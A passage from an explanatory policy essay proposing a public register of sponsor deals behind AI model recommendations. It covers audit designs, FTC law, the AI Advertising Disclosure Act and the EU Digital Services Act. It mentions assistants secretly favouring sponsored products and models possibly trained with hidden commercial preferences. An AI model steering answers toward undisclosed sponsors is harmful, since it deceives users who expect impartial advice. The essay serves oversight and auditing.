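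The reported payments totalled $120 million. They rose from $17.3 million in 2017 to $24.6 million in 2023, and general payments such as meals and consulting fees accounted for $6.7 million of that $7.3 million increase. Palmer also reports that hospital committees often decide which software to buy, but companies don't have to report payments to committee members who are non-clinical administrators. Genevieve Kanter, one of the researchers, suggests extending the rules to products that don't need the regulator's authorisation, and considering payments to people who aren't health care providers.

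The register also omits patient groups. Drug companies fund these groups, which advise patients and lobby on their behalf, and a patient may not know who pays for the advice. Senators Grassley and Hassan reintroduced a bill in September 2025 that would add the groups to the register, according to Latham & Watkins' *Bipartisan Bill Aims to Expand Sunshine Act Reporting for Manufacturers* (2025). The bill would cover payments made directly or through a third party, but not a drug company's payments to a software company, such as Purdue's to Practice Fusion or an advertiser's to OpenEvidence.

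### What a register for assistants should contain

Each entry in a register for assistants should describe one commercial arrangement between a sponsor and the company that runs the assistant. The table below lists nine proposed fields.

| Field | What the company would enter | Audit that the field makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Payer | The company that benefits, and any agency that paid on its behalf | Live audits that include sponsors whose ads the simulated accounts never saw |
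| Product | Brand and model, with a standard code such as a barcode number | Sponsored product's share of its category, and a choice of placebo products |
| Route | Separate ad, text in the model's input, system prompt, ranking, commission or training | Paired prompts, reordered lists or live tests aimed at the right part of the system |
| Dates | When the parties signed, when the arrangement began, changed and ended | Event studies and checks for earlier trends |
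| Countries | Where it applies | Comparison with countries where it doesn't |
| User plans | Free, low-cost or paid plans that it covers | Triple difference between plans |
| Query categories | Subjects on which it can affect what the user sees | Tests of the relevant questions, with other subjects as placebos |
| Amount or commission rate | Money paid in each period, or the percentage of each sale | Dose-response tests |
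| Model version | Model and system prompt in use on each date | Separation of a sponsor's campaign from a product update |

A register for assistants should require a separate date and amount for each product, to avoid the inexact dates and combined amounts in Open Payments. Companies with nothing to report should have to state that, so researchers can tell a true zero from a missing report.

Knowing the query categories can greatly reduce the number of answers an audit needs. Suppose that Aster, the invented coffee-machine brand, buys ads that appear only when Americans on the free plan ask about cheap machines, and that such questions make up 5 percent of all coffee-machine questions. If the ads raise Aster's recommendation rate on those questions from 30 to 36 percent, its rate across all coffee-machine questions rises by 0.3 percentage points. By the formula used for paired prompts, an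 auditor who asks only the targeted questions needs about 960 independent answers before the campaign and as many after it, compared with about 367,000 each time for an auditor who samples all coffee-machine questions.

Commission rates allow a different test, because they vary between sellers and change over time. An auditor could estimate

share(i,t) = a(i) + b(t) + θ · rate(i,t) + error

Here share(i,t) is how often the assistant recommends seller i in period t, a(i) is a constant for each seller, and b(t) is a constant for each period, as in the event studies of doctors. The coefficient θ is the change in the recommendation rate, in percentage points, for each extra percentage point of commission. Suppose a hotel raises its commission from 10 to 15 percent and its recommendation rate rises from 20 to 24 percent. A similar hotel in another city keeps its commission at 10 percent, and its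 recommendation rate rises from 20 to 21 percent. Then θ is (4 − 1) ÷ 5, or 0.6. A hotel with many empty rooms might raise its commission and cut its prices in the same month, so the auditor would also need to record prices.

The register should also include arrangements that involve no money, such as a seller giving data to the assistant's owner in return for a better position in the recommendations. It should list the owner's own products too if the owner gives them priority. It would not reveal sellers who manipulate the assistant without the owner's cooperation.

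### Records and access beyond the register

A complete register would show who paid but not what the assistant did in return, so auditors would also need past system prompts. A company that doesn't want to publish its prompts could publish a cryptographic hash of each one on the day it takes effect. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and changing even one word of the text produces a different code. If the company adds random characters to the prompt before computing the hash, outsiders can't recover the prompt, but an investigator who later obtains the archived version can check that nobody has altered it. This method wouldn't reveal a prompt whose hash the company never published.

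The outcome record is more sensitive, because people tell assistants about their health, debts and families. Researchers could do most of their work with weekly counts of how often the assistant recommended each brand, divided by query category, country, plan and model version. To protect individuals further, the company could add a small random number to each count. If the typical error is 14, the count is still accurate to within about 1 percent for a brand with 2,000 recommendations, but almost meaningless for a brand with 12. Random errors tend to average out over many brands, whereas deleting small counts, as Medicare's prescribing file does, can bias the results. Counts don't reveal whether the assistant asked slanted questions or cast doubt on a rival, so a few approved researchers would still need to read conversations on the company's own computers, with names and other identifying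 details removed.

Companies could also keep a random group of users free of both ads and instructions to favour partners. Suppose an assistant answers 10 million shopping questions a week and the group contains 1 percent of users, who would get about 100,000 of those answers. If answers are independent, one week of data would be enough to detect a rise in a sponsor's recommendation rate from 20 to about 20.4 percent. ChatGPT's ads were bringing in $1 billion a year by August, so leaving 1 percent of typical users without ads would cost OpenAI about $10 million a year.

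Everyone in that group would still use the same trained model, so auditors also need earlier versions to check whether the company trained a preference into it. A company could keep each version available to auditors for, say, two years after withdrawing it.

This work depends on people who could face retaliation. A company can close an auditor's simulated accounts or sue the auditor for breaching its terms of use, so the law should protect audits that follow published privacy rules and don't overload the service. Employees who report secret deals need protection too. In American health care, the False Claims Act lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. The Hospitalist mentions such a case against the drug company Biogen, which involved alleged kickbacks and was settled in 2022. The act concerns false claims for government money, so it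 would rarely help someone who reports that a shopping assistant secretly favours a brand of laptop.

### What American law already covers

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* summarises the standard as a material statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and affect what the consumer does. In 2020 the financial comparison site LendEDU agreed to pay $350,000 to settle FTC charges that it had deceived consumers by selling lenders higher positions in rankings it presented as objective. A company that sold recommendations while promising that its assistant gave impartial advice would be doing much the same thing.

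In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on companies that distort their AI systems' outputs, approving it for public comment by two votes to none. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the commission explained that doing this for undisclosed objectives may deceive consumers. National Law Review's *FTC Frames AI Output Steering as a Potential Section 5 Risk* (2026) adds that a company creates an expectation by marketing its system as accurate or objective. Selling hidden influence over answers would fit this reasoning. But the proposal is mainly about ideology, and PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) reports that it targets a Colorado law on AI. Even a final version would only explain how the FTC interprets existing law, and wouldn't by itself require companies to keep or publish records of their sponsors.

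The FTC has also acted against false claims about AI products. Covington's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) cites a January 2025 order against DoNotPay over its "robot lawyer". DLA Piper (2026) describes a later action against the media company CMG, with proposed orders that forbid it from misrepresenting its advertising services. In these cases the FTC could compare a company's advertising with its product. To prove that an assistant secretly favours sponsors, it would need the kinds of evidence described above.

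The Anti-Kickback Statute could also apply if a drug company paid for a medical AI assistant to recommend its drug. Bioethics Today's *Clinical Decision Support Systems* explains that this law generally prohibits payments for referrals to products or services that federal health programmes cover, and that Purdue's payment to Practice Fusion violated it. The statute also covers payments for recommending such products. An ordinary labelled ad beside an unchanged answer would be a much weaker case, since prosecutors have to prove that the parties acted knowingly and willfully. The law doesn't apply to flights, laptops or other products outside these programmes.

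### Bills in Congress and the states

The *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* (2026), which Representative Seth Magaziner introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in August 2026, comes closer to a register. The bill would apply to consumer assistants with more than 50,000 monthly users. Companies would have to disclose when a commercial arrangement leads an assistant to mention a product, change a ranking or leave out a brand. They would also have to disclose affiliate links and any system prompts, retrieved sources or training data that a sponsor provided or funded under such an arrangement. These requirements cover most of the ways payment can influence an answer.

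The bill would also require each company to keep an up-to-date registry of its commercial arrangements. The registry would be internal, and researchers would have no right under the bill to see it. The FTC and state attorneys general could enforce the law, and injured users could sue for their losses or up to $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A court could triple the award if the company acted knowingly.

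The registry's weak point is its definition of a commercial arrangement, which includes only deals that influence the content of an AI-generated response. A company that believes its ads have no influence could leave them out, and nobody would have the records needed to test that belief. The registry would be more useful if it listed every deal that might influence an answer and let auditors determine which ones do.

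Although the registry is private, another provision would let users ask during a conversation whether any response they had received was subject to a commercial arrangement. Auditors could ask this through simulated accounts after every answer and build their own exposure record, but the replies would use the same narrow definition.

*Magaziner Introduces Bill to Require AI Chatbots and Search Results to Disclose* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Seth Magaziner, lists two consumer organisations that support the bill. It also cites a study, apparently by Wu and colleagues, in which almost all models favoured sponsored flights. PolicySoup's *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* (2026) lists the bill as H.R. 10146 and says it is with the House Committee on Energy and Commerce.

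In January, Senator Edward Markey asked the heads of seven technology companies about their plans for chatbot advertising (Office of Sen. Edward Markey, 2026). His bill, the Youth AI Privacy Act, would ban chatbot ads to minors. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states and tracks whether those advancing restrict advertising or require independent audits.

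### ChatGPT under the EU's Digital Services Act

The European Union already requires the largest online services to keep a public archive of the ads they show, and ChatGPT will soon come under that rule. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the first time it had classified an AI chatbot as a search engine (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU, and the threshold is 45 million. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026).

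Article 39 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires a searchable ad repository that software can also query. Each ad has to stay there until a year after it last appeared, according to Hannes Snellman's *Art. 39 DSA*, which reproduces the text. The repository has to show the ad and its product, the advertiser, the payer if different, the dates, the main targeting criteria and the number of people reached. These details would supply several of the fields proposed above, and auditors could use them to see which campaigns their simulated accounts had missed. ChatGPT's ads began spreading across Europe in August, so a campaign that ended before January may never appear in the repository.

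The archive has no fields for prices, commission rates, user plans or model versions. It might also omit the payments that most directly affect advice. The act defines an advertisement as something a service presents in return for payment specifically for promoting it, and a company could argue that a commission on completed purchases doesn't meet this definition. *Advertising in AI systems* (2025) points out that a model can generate commercial content separately for each user. An archive of finished ads has no obvious place for text that only one person saw.

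The labelling rules also fit ChatGPT imperfectly. Article 26 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022) requires online platforms to label ads, but the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine. EU consumer law fills part of this gap by prohibiting undisclosed payments for a higher position in search results, though it is unclear whether a single recommendation in a conversation counts as a search result.

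Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives outside researchers two kinds of access to data. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that researchers vetted by regulators can request internal data to study systemic risks and OpenAI's efforts to reduce them. Others, including those at nonprofits, have a right to data publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. The nonprofit AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites. The act's list of systemic risks includes harm to consumer protection and public health, so vetted researchers have a reasonable basis for requesting records on paid recommendations.

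It is uncertain how much of ChatGPT researchers can study, because the designation rests on the search function and many conversations never involve a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. Commercial steering could occur in either kind of conversation, since a preference in the trained model could affect answers with and without a search. If OpenAI could exclude conversations without a search, researchers would lose the simplest way to find out whether a bias comes from the model or from the pages it retrieved.

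### Proposals from medicine

Nina Singh and Michelle Mello proposed rules in *JAMA* in 2026 for advertising in AI tools that help doctors make decisions. According to Silva's summary in *AI-Powered CDS in Medicine*, they want companies to separate ads from clinical answers, label them clearly and accept strict limits on targeting ads by a doctor's specific query. Health systems and professional organisations would provide continuing oversight. Singh and Mello acknowledge that subscriptions would avoid some of the risk, but advertising lets doctors use the tools even if their employers don't subscribe.

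The limit on targeting would also help auditors. If a company showed a heart drug's ad regardless of what doctors asked, the ad would no longer appear mainly beside questions to which that drug is a likely answer, so the audit would be closer to a randomised experiment. Health systems could be especially useful overseers because they hold prescribing records and could check whether their doctors' prescribing changed when an ad campaign began.

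The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of US doctors, takes a stricter position on a narrower group of products. In *AI chatbots and mental health*, it tells Congress that chatbots for mental health support should be free of sponsorship bias and of any business model that influences their guidance, and that it would strongly discourage advertising in them. According to Healthcare Dive, the AMA also wants Congress to ban ads aimed at children and require continuous monitoring of safety and performance. Medical Economics' *AMA presses Congress for guardrails on AI chatbots* (2026) adds that the AMA wants the FTC to enforce the rules against deceptive practices.

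People in a mental health crisis are poorly able to judge whether advice is commercial, which is a good reason for a stricter rule. But a rule for specialised products wouldn't cover the many people who ask general assistants about their mental health. Safety monitoring would also miss most steering among acceptable treatments unless it included records of who paid.

### Objections to registers and outside access

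Separating ads from answers removes the most direct route for steering, and requiring it would probably prevent more steering than labels do. Further safeguards are still needed, because separation doesn't cover commissions, paid rankings in outside sources or the owner's own products, and outsiders can't confirm that it works without testing the answers. A company with effective separation would have little to hide, since its register would list only separate ads and its users with and without ads would receive the same recommendations.

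Competition might discipline companies without new rules. Snyder, in *Advertising in AI Chatbots*, notes that OpenAI's biggest competitors advertised themselves as ad-free during the Super Bowl, so at least some companies think users care. But users are less likely to switch assistants over steering they don't notice than over visible ads, and most participants in the e-book experiment didn't notice the steering.

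Trade secrets are a more serious concern. If commission rates were published, sellers could see what their rivals pay and might use this to coordinate. The public register could give broad ranges after a delay of several months, and approved researchers could see exact figures immediately. The Digital Services Act similarly lets a company ask to change a researcher's data request that would expose confidential information (Hannes Snellman, *Chapter III*). Auditors can often work with old data, for example in an event study of last year's campaigns.

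Sellers could also use the records to manipulate assistants. A published system prompt might show them which words to put on a product page, and detailed query categories might show which questions their rivals had neglected. This risk is a good reason to let only approved auditors see prompts and detailed logs. It is a weaker reason to withhold payers' names, products and dates, which reveal little about how the assistant chooses.

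A basic register should cost companies that already sell ads a modest amount, because they need to know who pays, for what and when to bill them. Open Payments already handles millions of entries a year. Recording model versions and keeping old models available would cost more. A threshold could spare small businesses, but it would have to be chosen carefully. A hotel-booking assistant with 60,000 monthly users would be covered by Magaziner's bill but would be far below the EU's threshold of 45 million, even though it might earn most of its revenue from commissions.

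Companies could still leave deals out of a register. Doctors can dispute entries about themselves in medical payment registers, and sponsors could similarly check what an assistant's owner reports about them. But neither party to a secret deal would want to correct the record. Random inspections of contracts and invoices would catch some omissions. A register would also make a case against a company easier to prove, because a company that had filed a false report could no longer argue that it had merely been silent about its sponsors.
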